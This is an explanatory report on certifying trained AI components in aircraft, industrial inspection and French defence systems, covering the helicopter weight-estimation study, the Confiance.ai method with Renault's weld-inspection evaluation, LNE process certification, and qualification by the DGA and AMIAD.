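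For a helicopter with a maximum weight of 5 tonnes, the average error would be 95 kilograms. The figures in the paper's sample-size calculation imply that this is about 6% of the range between the empty and maximum weights, which is the only part of the weight the network has to estimate. The requirements limit the average error but not the largest one. In the 2025 version, the largest error on the test data was about ten times the average. If the estimate is used for a terrain warning, one large underestimate of the weight could matter more than a low average error.

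The test set has 2,110 samples, and the researchers calculated that they needed at least 1,811 to be 99% confident that the average error on all possible data is within 5% of the measured average. They also drew 10,000 random resamples of the test errors, which put the average error below 2% with the same confidence. Both calculations depend on the test flights being representative of those in service.

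The team changed the network to make it easier to verify. In the original design, the values in the memory had no upper limit, so nobody could rule out an overflow. The new design limits the main quantities inside each step to between 0 and 1. The memory starts at zero and now grows by at most 1 per step, so it can't exceed 25 after 25 steps. The team used a formal tool that carries ranges through the layers, as in abstract interpretation, to show that every intermediate result fits its number format. The redesign changes what the network computes, so the developers may need to train it further to recover its accuracy.

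The helicopter team puts the weights in a separate configuration file, which lets it retrain the network without changing the code. Dmitriev and colleagues had ruled this option out for large networks as impossible to verify. The team shows that the arithmetic is safe for any weights below a set size, checks that the trained weights are below that size, and relies on test statistics for accuracy. Each retraining would still require new accuracy results.

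ACETONE could not generate the code because it doesn't support LSTMs. The team instead modelled the network by hand in SCADE, a design tool whose qualified code generator removes the need for some low-level tests. This time they also required an exact copy of the trained model. Eight of the nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format gave the same output as the trained model for every test input. The ninth failed because its compiler used the combined multiply-and-add instruction. The outputs matched after a stricter compiler setting turned that instruction off. An exact copy was therefore feasible for a small network whose arithmetic the team controlled, but this is weaker evidence that one is feasible for a large image network.

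The researchers measured the running time on both computers and concluded that speed was not a concern. The fastest version used 16-bit integers on the T1042. They did not calculate a worst-case execution time. A full certification project would need one that allows for cache effects and delays between cores.

Several other tasks remain before an authority could approve the system. The team assumed DAL C, which a safety assessment still has to confirm. The system also needs a second model to detect unfamiliar inputs, and that model uses unsupervised learning. The draft industry standard does not cover unsupervised learning, and EASA's Issue 2 accepts it only up to DAL D, so the manufacturer may have to replace the model with a conventional check or agree on separate evidence with EASA. The final standard is not yet available either. Valot and colleagues describe their documents as a good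 starting point for certification.

### Surrogate models in avionics

Engineers can check an installed surrogate model more easily than an installed weight estimator, because they can compare the target computer's output with the original calculation. This comparison measures the combined training and implementation error without labelled flight data.

Airbus already uses surrogate models widely in engineering. Grihon's *Surrogate Models at Airbus* lists replacing slow simulations with faster models, building models from measurements, and giving outside users access to Airbus simulations. An engineer on the ground can check a suspicious result against the full simulation, but an on-board computer may not have the time or memory to run it, so the developers have to establish the surrogate's limits beforehand.

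*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes two kinds of property that Airbus would want to prove. The first is local stability, which means that the output must stay between a lower and an upper limit when the inputs change by, for example, up to 5%. The second is partial monotonicity. For example, the braking estimate must not improve when a brake gets worse.

In 2026 Gabreau, Valot and colleagues presented a paper on implementing and certifying surrogates in avionics. According to Valot and colleagues, it measures performance and stability similarly to the helicopter study but gives less detail on how to write the requirements, especially for robustness and stability. Together, the two studies suggest that the same implementation method can work for both kinds of model.

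Some surrogates lack a complete reference to copy. De Champeaux, Polette and colleagues, working with Airbus Helicopters, propose a network that imitates a cockpit alerting system. The existing system gives an alert when a value crosses a fixed threshold. The network would instead show continuously how close the helicopter is to an alert, which could reduce both false alarms and late warnings. But the existing system only outputs alert or no alert, so engineers can't use it by itself to check the network's intermediate values.

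## The Confiance.ai method and the certification of development processes

A manufacturer that wants to install a trained component has to combine many methods, from dataset specifications to code generators. Different groups developed these methods, often for a single sector. The Confiance.ai programme tried to join them into one engineering process that a carmaker, a shipbuilder and an aircraft manufacturer could all follow. The testing laboratory LNE instead audits and certifies the processes that individual companies already use.

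### The programme

Confiance.ai was the technical pillar of a *Grand Défi* ("grand challenge"), a French public investment programme to make AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (Morvan, 2024) describes the other two pillars, which dealt with standards and with the evaluation of applications. The budget was €45 million over four years from January 2021, according to the press release *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021).

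IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists the programme's 13 founding members: seven industrial groups (including Airbus and Renault), two IT companies (Atos and Sopra Steria) and four research organisations (including CEA and the computer science institute Inria). Other laboratories and companies, including ONERA and LNE, joined later and brought the total to nearly 50 partners. The programme ended in September 2024, according to the French news site ActuIA.

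The partners spent the first year reviewing existing methods and then worked on industrial use cases. They started with six, including weld inspection, the interpretation of aerial photographs and collision avoidance for drones. By the end of the programme there were 13, according to Mangeant (2025), who chaired its executive committee.

The case for a single method is that the same technical problems come up in every sector. Engineers have to measure how a network reacts to blurred images whether the images show welds or runways. But sectors differ in how much risk is acceptable and what evidence their authorities will accept. A common method can include robustness measurements, but each team still has to find out from its own sector how much robustness is enough.

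### How the partners built the method

*MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, by Awadid, Robert and Langlois, describes how the programme built its end-to-end method. The programme took the overall structure from draft standards, including the joint aviation standard, and the details from its own research, partly by interviewing the researchers. The method has the familiar V shape for the system and a W shape for the machine-learning model.

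The researchers recorded the method as a set of linked diagrams in Capella, a systems engineering tool. Each diagram shows activities, the engineering role responsible for each, and what one activity passes to the next. An engineer can open the step "evaluate the trained model", then "evaluate robustness", and then the individual tests with the tools the researchers recommend.

Awadid and colleagues list the disciplines involved as data and knowledge engineering, algorithm engineering, systems and software engineering, safety and cybersecurity, and cognitive engineering, which deals with how people use the system. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022), a paper from the programme's first year, divides the work on a model into six phases. The table applies these phases to Renault's weld inspection case, and its pairing of disciplines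 with phases is illustrative.

| Phase | Main disciplines | What the team produces for weld inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specification | Systems, safety | Intended purpose, ODD, safety requirement |
| Data engineering | Data | Labelled photographs and a record for each one |
| Algorithm design | Algorithm | A trained model with three possible answers |
| Implementation | Software | A working component with a measured response time |
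| Evaluation | Algorithm, safety | Evaluation specification, test sets, measures and results |
| Deployment | Systems, cognitive | Rules for sending photographs to the operator |

### Weld inspection at Renault

At Renault, a human operator inspects the welding seams on car bodies. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* describes an AI system intended to approve good welds from photographs so that the operator has fewer to check. The system labels each weld "OK", "KO" (defective) or "unknown", and the operator reviews every weld not labelled "OK". The safety requirement is that the system never labels a defective weld "OK".

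The ODD allows the seam to be rotated by up to 10° and shifted by up to 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels. It also sets limits on brightness and allows some blur from the vibration of the production line. Outside these conditions, the system must output "unknown".

The dataset has about 114,000 photographs of 12 types of seam. Only 1.4%, or about 1,600, show a defect. Each photograph comes with a record of its seam, blur and brightness, so a reviewer can check how well the data cover the ODD. The record also shows whether an expert or an operator labelled the photograph. This matters because some of the operators' labels may be wrong, since inconsistent human inspection is one of Renault's reasons for wanting the system.

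During design, the team has to decide how sure the model must be before it approves a weld. *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, written for a public competition on this use case, gives a cost for each outcome:

| | Answer "OK" | Answer "KO" | Answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good weld | 0.4 | 30 | 20 |
| Defective weld | 3,000 | 26.4 | 41 |

If the probability that a weld is defective is *p*, answering "OK" costs 3,000*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) on average, and answering "unknown" costs 41*p* + 20(1 − *p*). The two costs are equal when *p* is about 0.66%, so the policy with the lowest average cost is to answer "OK" below that threshold, "KO" above about 41%, and "unknown" in between. This policy works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, so the protocol also scores how well they match the actual error rates.

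For evaluation, Confiance.ai recommends first testing robustness on altered images, then attempting an expensive formal proof only if the results are satisfactory. The programme also adopted assurance cases to organise the evidence, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance AI project deploying AI in the service of critical systems*.

Under the weld protocol, the evaluators first specify the behaviour they want to check, then the data needed to check it, and then the measures. They create blurred, darkened, brightened, rotated and shifted copies of the photographs. However, the ranges do not match the published ODD. The evaluators rotate images by up to 30°, three times the stated limit, but shift them by at most 20 pixels in each direction, a fifth of the stated limit. Most of the permitted range of positions is therefore untested, even when the robustness score is good. The evaluators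 also set the limits for blur and brightness by eye.

### What the weld results show

IRT SystemX calls the Renault case the first end-to-end evaluation of the method. Renault had already shown that automatic inspection was feasible, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it, especially for critical welds. The programme's partners then evaluated the system's robustness, explanations and monitoring. IRT SystemX's announcement includes no error rates from this work.

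The best overall score in the 2025 competition rose from 30 to 85 out of 100 over a few months and more than a thousand submissions, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). If the teams could see their scores after each attempt, part of the improvement may come from adapting to the test images.

For comparison, an artificial reference solution in the protocol that misclassified 2.5% to 5% of the images, and had a 5% error rate in recognising unfamiliar images, scored about 90. If such a system inspected 10,000 welds, of which 140 were defective, and its errors were equally common on good and defective welds, it would approve between 3.5 and 7 defective welds on average, whereas Renault's requirement allows none.

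The dataset is too small to show that the requirement is met. The standard evaluation set, a fifth of the data, contains about 320 defective welds. Even if a system caught all of them, by the 3/*p* rule the result would show, with 95% confidence, only that it misses fewer than about 1% of defects.

### Combining attributes into one score

The competition's overall score follows an idea that Confiance.ai had been developing for several years. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, set it out in 2023. They note that, strictly speaking, nobody can measure trustworthiness, because measurement compares a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind. They propose to assess it in four steps instead:

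1. Arrange the attributes in a tree. The main branches are technology (such as accuracy, robustness and safety), interaction with people, ethics, and relations with third parties such as auditors.
2. Choose a measure for each attribute at the end of a branch.
3. Convert every measure to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the stakeholders are fully satisfied.
4. Combine the results into scores for the higher branches and finally for the whole system.

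For example, suppose Renault compares two inspection systems on three attributes (the figures are invented). Detection scores 1 if a system misses no defects and 0 if it misses 10% or more. Robustness is the share of answers that stay the same when the photograph is slightly blurred. Explanation is the share of detected defects that the system marks in the right place.

| Attribute | Weight | System A | System B |
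|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.4 | 0.9 (misses 1%) | 0.5 (misses 5%) |
| Robustness | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Explanation | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.78 | 0.80 |

System B wins, although it misses five times as many defects. Its good explanations do not help with a missed defect, because the operator never sees that photograph. Its robustness does not help either if the system approves the same defective weld in both sharp and blurred photographs. Explainability and robustness are valuable only if detection is good, and a weighted sum cannot express this dependence. Mattioli and colleagues call the weighted sum's assumption that the criteria are independent a major limitation.

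They suggest the Choquet integral, which weights groups of attributes as well as single ones. The calculation starts with the lowest score, which every attribute reaches. It then adds each further increase, multiplied by the weight of the group of attributes that reach the higher level. Suppose Renault gives robustness and explanation a joint weight of 0.3 instead of 0.6, because they are worth little without detection. System B then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and System A ranks higher with 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.78.

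Even this method lets strength in one respect partly offset weakness in another. A system that missed a tenth of all defects but was perfect in the other two respects would still score 0.3. Where a safety rule sets a limit, engineers have to check that limit separately and reject any system that breaks it. In aviation, for instance, good explanations cannot compensate for a rate of catastrophic failures above 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. An overall score is more useful for ranking the systems that pass every such check.

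Mattioli and colleagues described the aggregation step as work in progress, and two years later the weld competition still used a weighted average. Performance counted for 30%, robustness for 25%, recognition of unfamiliar images for 20%, handling of uncertainty for 15%, and generalisation to new weld types and handling of gradual change for 5% each.

The cost table also replaces Renault's absolute requirement with a finite penalty. Approving a good weld costs 19.6 less than sending it to the operator, and approving a defective one costs 2,959 more, so about 151 correct approvals offset one missed defect. There are only about 70 good welds for each defective one, so approving every weld is a bad policy, and the organisers confirmed that it scores very low. But a system that usually detects defects can miss a few and still score well.

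### The tools and the association

The programme published its results on a website called the Body of Knowledge. In *ML System Engineering Supported by a Body of Knowledge*, Mattioli, Tachet and colleagues describe how they collected definitions and practices from standards, scientific papers and projects such as DEEL, then linked them in a graph. An engineer can look up an activity and find the related concepts and guidance.

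Mangeant counts more than 130 guides and methods and more than 50 software components. IRT SystemX sorts the components into nine groups. Three cover robustness, explainability and uncertainty, and the other six cover stages of the engineering process, from data management to running the system in service. According to IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems*, Renault worked with two of the data tools, DebiAI and Pixano.

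Research programmes often leave behind software that nobody maintains. To avoid this, Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales spent a year preparing a permanent organisation, with state support. They founded the non-profit European Trustworthy AI Association in Brussels in September 2025. During the preparatory year, the group made about 30 open-source releases, and more than 30 organisations joined, including companies and laboratories from eight countries, among them Germany, Norway, Greece and Canada.

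The association maintains the method and the tools, supports and trains its members' engineers, and runs competitions such as the one on welds. Its working groups plan research and contribute to international and European standards. It planned to recruit more members across Europe in 2026 and to add tools that members had developed.

Confiance.ai did not cover generative AI, so new research has moved to a separate project. In June 2026, IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) announced a 48-month project called CSIA ("trust in AI systems"), with six industrial and three academic partners. It covers generative AI and hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with physical models or explicit rules. The partners plan to test their methods on about ten use cases, including a system that helps air traffic controllers sequence arrivals and departures. They intend to add the results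 to the association's method.

### Evidence that companies use the method

Most of the published evidence comes from the programme's own members. Air Liquide, for example, used Confiance.ai methods to improve a system that counts gas bottles from camera images. Software removed raindrops and snowflakes from the images and made night scenes look like day, so the company did not have to retrain its model. IRT SystemX reports a precision above 98%. In its technical sense, precision is the share of detections that are actual bottles, so the figure does not measure how many bottles the system missed.

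Thales has gone furthest in public towards adopting the approach. In January 2026 it published its own process for developing critical AI systems in *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle*, and cited Confiance.ai. The citation suggests that the programme influenced a large manufacturer, although Thales was a founding member and helped write the original method.

Little evidence comes from outside Confiance.ai. *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images* cites the competition's dataset and protocol, and combines conformal prediction with a rule that chooses the answer with the lowest cost. The researchers report that their method avoids catastrophic failures but is not the best in every setting. Their work shows that the public material is useful to other researchers, but not that a company has followed the whole Confiance.ai method. Companies seldom publish their internal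 procedures, so some may use it without saying so.

There is little independent criticism either, and the most specific reservations come from the people who built the method. In early 2024, Awadid and colleagues wrote that the method did not yet cover every engineering step. The researchers had tested each technique separately but had not yet tested sequences of them on the same use case. The Renault evaluation began to fill that gap. Neither IRT SystemX's 2024 announcement nor the association's 2025 summary reports that a safety authority has approved a product developed with the method.

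Some public statements claim more than this evidence supports. Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems* asks whether a passenger should board an aircraft that uses AI. Fateh Kaakai, who co-chairs the joint standards group, answers: "You can board the aircraft because a framework is in place". The joint standard is still a draft, and even a finished framework would protect passengers only if the aircraft's makers had met its requirements.

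### LNE's process certificate

LNE, which also worked on EASA's MLEAP project, offers a voluntary certificate for companies that develop AI. It began work on the requirements in 2020 with a group of developers, evaluators and users, and then invited public comments. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* lists four processes that its auditors examine:

| Process | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
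| Design | Turn the customer's needs, and any rules that apply, into a specification |
| Development | Turn the specification into a version ready for evaluation, with attention to training and data quality |
| Evaluation | Check that version against the specification, using defined protocols, measures and tools |
| Maintenance | Keep the system within its specification after deployment, including when its performance declines |

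LNE's *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle* sets out the certification procedure. LNE first reviews the company's documents, then audits the company, and a committee examines the file before LNE decides. Auditors return after 12 and 24 months, and the company must renew the certificate after three years. LNE also certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI activities as a whole.

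LNE publishes testimonials from three clients: the road builder Colas, the bank Crédit Agricole and the consultancy Axionable. None of the testimonials mentions an aircraft, a train or a weapon system. Crédit Agricole accurately refers to its certified project method. Colas says that certifying its "solution", a product called Infracare, reassured potential customers. This wording could lead a buyer to think LNE had approved the product itself.

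LNE says that its standard does not set requirements for the AI functions themselves, because these depend on how the system is used. Suppose a certified company builds two weld inspection systems, one for a customer who wants it to miss fewer than 1% of defects and one for a customer who accepts 10%. If the company specifies, tests and documents both correctly, both can come out of the same certified process, although one may miss ten times as many defects as the other. The company can also correctly evaluate a system against a specification that leaves out a danger, such as glare on the camera, and never notice the problem.

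Process evidence under DO-178C concerns one product, whereas LNE's requirements are the same for every sector that uses machine learning. An LNE certificate gives a buyer some reason to expect that a supplier keeps proper records and tests its systems before delivery. The buyer still has to ask for the specification and the test results.

Other certification bodies assess the AI system itself. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) present one such scheme, from the Austrian testing company TÜV Austria, and say that there are still few practical ways to certify AI systems as safe. Assessors could use the data records and test protocols that a certified process produces, but they would have to examine each product separately.

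## Qualifying AI in French defence systems

LNE certifies a process, so the buyer still has to judge the product. When the French state is the buyer, its own engineers do this at the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the defence procurement agency. The DGA, which supplied the most contributors to the DEEL white paper, writes the requirements for a new weapon system, buys it and decides whether to accept it. This decision, called qualification, covers both the product's safety and how well it does its military job.

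The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper whose authors include staff of Thales and the missile maker MBDA, illustrates the difference with an example. A fighter aircraft uses a trained model to detect anti-aircraft missile batteries on the ground. During the night the enemy covers the batteries with vegetation, and the next day the model no longer detects them. Nothing on the aircraft has broken, and it is as airworthy as before, but the model no longer works as intended and the crew may be shot down.

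### Who specifies, tests and approves

The *Circulaire N° 2024/118/ARM/DGA/D relative à l'exercice de l'autorité technique* (2024) of the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA) sets out how the agency checks that equipment is safe for people and property. The project team gives the manufacturer the safety requirements, assembles a file of evidence and then declares the equipment qualified. A separate DGA group, the technical authority, writes a safety opinion independently of the project teams. The armed forces help to set the safety objectives.

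The project team can consult the technical authority before the purchase, before the design begins, after the qualification tests and during service. For a trained component, the consultation before design may matter most, because that is when the authority says what evidence it will need. If a manufacturer learns only after training that it needed to keep a separate test set, it may have to start again.

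Each opinion must state its assumptions and any limits on use, in language that non-specialists can understand. It can also carry a time limit, which would suit a model whose training data about the enemy soon goes out of date. An opinion generally covers dangers to the crew, the operators and nearby friendly troops, including dangers from equipment failure in combat. The project team and the technical authority agree on the exact scope, so they would have to decide whether failing to detect a missile battery is a safety failure or only poor mission performance.

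If the technical authority cannot reach an opinion, it may offer a non-binding risk analysis instead. The project team may also decide not to consult the authority, but it must then record that decision and take responsibility for safety itself. None of these steps is specific to AI.

Military aircraft have additional rules. According to DSAÉ (2018), the technical authority is responsible for initial airworthiness, which includes the type certificate for a design. DSAÉ, the French state's aviation safety authority, then issues the airworthiness certificate for each aircraft.

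### What defence borrows from civil rules

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) bases this exclusion partly on the treaty article on national security and the role of public international law in defence policy. The use must be exclusive, so a manufacturer that sells the same image recogniser to an air force and an airline cannot rely on the exclusion for both.

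Defence engineers nevertheless reuse much of the civil framework. The European Defence Agency white paper uses the W-shaped development process from EASA's Issue 2 and the draft ED-324 standard. Under this process, teams can use DO-178C for the software and DO-254 for the hardware on the target computer. The white paper recommends starting from aviation, because that field has long experience of certifying platforms, and then adapting the objectives to military aircraft and weapons. For large generative models in defence, it also suggests borrowing from the AI Act's rules on risk management and data.

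Some people also work on both sides. Fateh Kaakai of Thales co-chairs the ED-324 group and co-wrote the white paper. Thales (2026) presents a single engineering cycle for aeronautics, space, defence and cybersecurity, and a supplier with one process would prefer to produce one set of evidence.

Some aircraft need both civil and military approval. A military transport aeroplane, for example, may drop loads over a conflict zone but also carry humanitarian aid. According to the European Defence Agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025), its maker normally obtains the civil type certificate first, and the military authority then issues a military certificate that includes it. French practice also takes account of civil approvals for smaller changes. A certification guide from the Ministère des Armées (2019) refers to a text on modifications and repairs that civil authorities have approved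 for civil-type aircraft in state service.

The civil evidence covers only part of what the military needs. The annex describes automated aerial refuelling, in which a vision system guides a tanker's boom to the receiving aircraft. The existing system uses conventional image processing, and machine learning could help it handle more types of aircraft, backgrounds and light. A safety assessment would estimate how often the boom might strike the receiver. Qualification would also have to establish how often the boom connects on a dark night, because the system must refuel aircraft as well as avoid striking them. The European Defence Agency says the parties still have to agree on military rules for AI to add to the civil ones. The civil texts also cover functions only up to DAL C. The DGA could accept a more critical function, but it would have no agreed civil method to follow.

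### AMIAD and the ministry's policy

The general policy of the Ministère des Armées covers qualification only briefly. In an AI strategy report, the ministry lists four guiding principles for "une IA de défense maîtrisée" (defence AI under control): freedom of action together with interoperability with allies; trustworthy, controlled and responsible AI; resilient systems that can evolve; and a core of sovereign technology. The second and third are hard to reconcile in qualification, because each time a system evolves, some of the evidence that it is trustworthy goes out of date.

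The ministry created its AI agency, AMIAD, on 1 May 2024 to turn experiments into systems the forces can use, according to AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* (2026). AMIAD's *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024) makes its director the ministry's technical authority for defence AI. The agency can label AI products and, where appropriate, certify them. It also develops products and advises on weapons programmes.

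A quality and certification unit at AMIAD checks the agency's own products and organises the method for evaluating outside products. Under the instruction, this unit reports to the same deputy director as the project managers, whereas the DGA circular separates the people who write safety opinions from those who run projects. AMIAD's arrangement may work well, but a sceptical user would want someone else to check the agency's own products. The instruction sets no criteria for a label or a certificate.

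Two technical authorities, the DGA and AMIAD, now have an interest in a weapon system that contains AI. The circular lets the DGA draw on outside bodies, so AMIAD could assess the model and the DGA could use the result in its opinion on the whole system. Both texts would allow this arrangement, though neither requires it.

The DGA is also working on its own rules. The Ministère des Armées' job notice *Ingénieur IA et sûreté de fonctionnement logiciel* advertises a post for a software dependability engineer who will take part in audits at manufacturers and help write and maintain the DGA's reference documents for certifying and qualifying AI-based systems.

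### An enemy who chooses the inputs

A failure rate measured on test images is an average over the conditions in those images. An enemy can look for the condition in which a model does worst and deliberately create it, whereas the weather a runway detector encounters is not chosen to make it fail. The figures below are invented.

| Appearance of the battery | Share missed | Share of batteries in the tests | Share after a night of camouflage |
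|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 1% | 90% | 0% |
| Under netting | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Under fresh branches | 60% | 1% | 100% |
| Overall miss rate | | 2.4% | 60% |

The model is the same in both cases. The test result of 2.4% was correct, but it stopped being relevant because the enemy changed how often each condition occurred. A conformal guarantee calculated on the old images would no longer hold either, and a proof of local robustness would not cover branches. A qualification team would therefore need to report the worst result for each condition an enemy could produce, as well as the average.

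Cybersecurity matters for attacks such as tampering with the training data, but it does not solve this problem, because an enemy can use branches to deceive the system without access to the aircraft's computers. The ministry's innovation agency and cyber command ran a challenge on securing AI, and the Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) announced two winning solutions.

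The European Defence Agency white paper is inconsistent about how urgent deception is. It uses the camouflaged batteries as its main example of why military AI needs rapid updates. Elsewhere it calls deception a remote concern while AI still lacks basic abilities, such as driving a vehicle from A to B without satellite navigation. The second view is reasonable for a supply vehicle far from the front, but much less convincing for a model that searches for missile batteries, because their crews have good reason to hide them.

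### Few images and moving conditions

Engineers of civil systems can define an operational design domain (ODD) and expect it to last. In aviation, for example, authorities regulate flight paths and airports and announce changes well in advance. In a conflict, the enemy changes tactics, equipment and appearance, so the system can meet conditions outside the ODD that engineers tested. Forces may also have to deploy to an unfamiliar region, which can make existing training data obsolete.

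New data are hard to obtain. For some military tasks only a few samples exist, and their owners often cannot share them. Secrecy also limits who can label the images and who can review the dataset independently. The European Defence Agency recommends synthetic images and models that need less data, including models first trained for civil purposes, but says developers need measurable evidence that synthetic data resemble data from the field. Researchers have struggled to provide this evidence even for runways, which are public and fixed in place.

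According to the white paper, checks during operation should make up for some of the missing evidence. A monitor detects unusual inputs or behaviour, and the system then switches to a backup or reduces its functions. The runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested had weak results, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on such checks. An enemy who knows that unfamiliar inputs make the system shut down could also use them to disable it.

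### Retraining overnight

The obvious response to the camouflage is to retrain the model before the next mission. The model's parameters stay fixed during each mission, unlike those of a system that learns in flight, which EASA does not accept. But every retrained model is a new function. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) refers to an "evidence currency problem" in fields that certify systems which change or degrade in service.

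Some of the evidence survives if the team changes only the weights:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Generated code and worst-case execution time | Still valid |
| Agreement between the trained and on-board versions | Quick to check again, with no labels needed |
| Results on the existing test images | The team can rerun them automatically |
| Performance against the new camouflage | The team needs new labelled images |
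| Formal proofs | The team has to repeat them |
| Monitors and conformal margins | The team has to recalibrate them |

Repeating a proof may take longer than one night, as it would for ACAS Xu with varying speeds. The shortage of new images is a harder problem. Suppose a reconnaissance flight brings back 30 independent images of covered batteries, and the team uses 18 for training and keeps 12 for testing. If the new model finds all 12, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the model misses fewer than about 22% of covered batteries. To show a miss rate below 5% with the same confidence, the team would need about 60 test images without an error, and it cannot train the model on any image it keeps for testing.

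The existing test set also wears out quickly if the team uses it every night to choose between several new models.

The European Defence Agency calls for "incremental qualification", in which a team tests each update in a controlled environment and then introduces it gradually into missions. It acknowledges that repeating the whole development cycle may take too long and that new approaches "need to be invented".

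### What Thales has said in public

The French manufacturer Thales' slides *Défense et IA* (2024) define validity as a guarantee that an AI system does what it should, everything it should and nothing else. This is close to the FAA's three overarching properties. The slides also include decoys, cyberattacks and misuse under robustness, whereas most proofs cover only small disturbances.

Thales (2024) says that it designs and qualifies AI systems under safety and security constraints suited to their criticality, autonomy and ability to adapt, and that this guarantees complete control of the technology. These statements describe a method but name no product, test set or error rate, so they do not show what Thales evaluated on a fielded system or how the DGA qualified it. The DGA circular and AMIAD's instruction set out procedures, so they do not show this for any system either.

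Good evidence may still exist without being public. Under the circular, the technical authority sends its opinion to the project team, which passes it to the forces, so outsiders would not normally see it. Publishing the conditions in which a detector fails would also help an enemy evade it.

### Whether urgency justifies lighter evidence

France has already made it easier to buy defence AI quickly. According to AASSDN's *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, the government has declared defence AI an essential security interest, which permits exceptional purchasing procedures. Some suppliers want approval to speed up as well. In *Software-defined assurance*, the defence AI company Helsing argues that assurance must keep pace with the battlefield and calls for investment in software infrastructure and new standards.

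Helsing would benefit from faster approval, but the argument is persuasive. Crews have to fly with the old model until the update is fully tested. In the invented example, the old model misses 60% of the covered batteries, and the 12 tests suggest that the new one misses fewer than 22%. That is far too little evidence for a civil certificate, but it may be enough to choose which model to fly with the next morning.

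However, those tests cover only the fault that the team set out to correct. A model trained on batteries under branches may start to mistake ordinary thickets for batteries, and a crew that trusts it may attack the wrong place, exposing people there to a risk they did not accept. A formal opinion on military AI published by Vie publique, the French government's information site, states that AI used in operations falls under the same humanitarian and French law as other military technology. A commander in a hurry must therefore still follow the legal rules on the use of force.

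Much of the delay is also avoidable. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, treats both speed and rigour as requirements. A team can automate its tests, agree on acceptance limits and collect images of ordinary vegetation before a conflict starts. It would then need to gather only the evidence about the new camouflage during the night, and could keep the old model ready in case the new one performs badly.

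Under the Direction générale de l'armement circular, the forces may already depart from a safety opinion when military circumstances justify it, particularly if this reduces the overall risk. They do so on their own responsibility and must inform the technical authority, which can ask for corrections. The technical authority therefore does not have to overstate weak evidence, and it is clear who has accepted the risk.

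This provision fits a commander who uses approved equipment outside its stated limits better than one who installs a retrained model, because a retrained model is a changed product. The circular provides only that the approval process may be repeated after a change. The DGA and the forces would have to agree beforehand which updates a unit can install after automatic tests and which need a new opinion.
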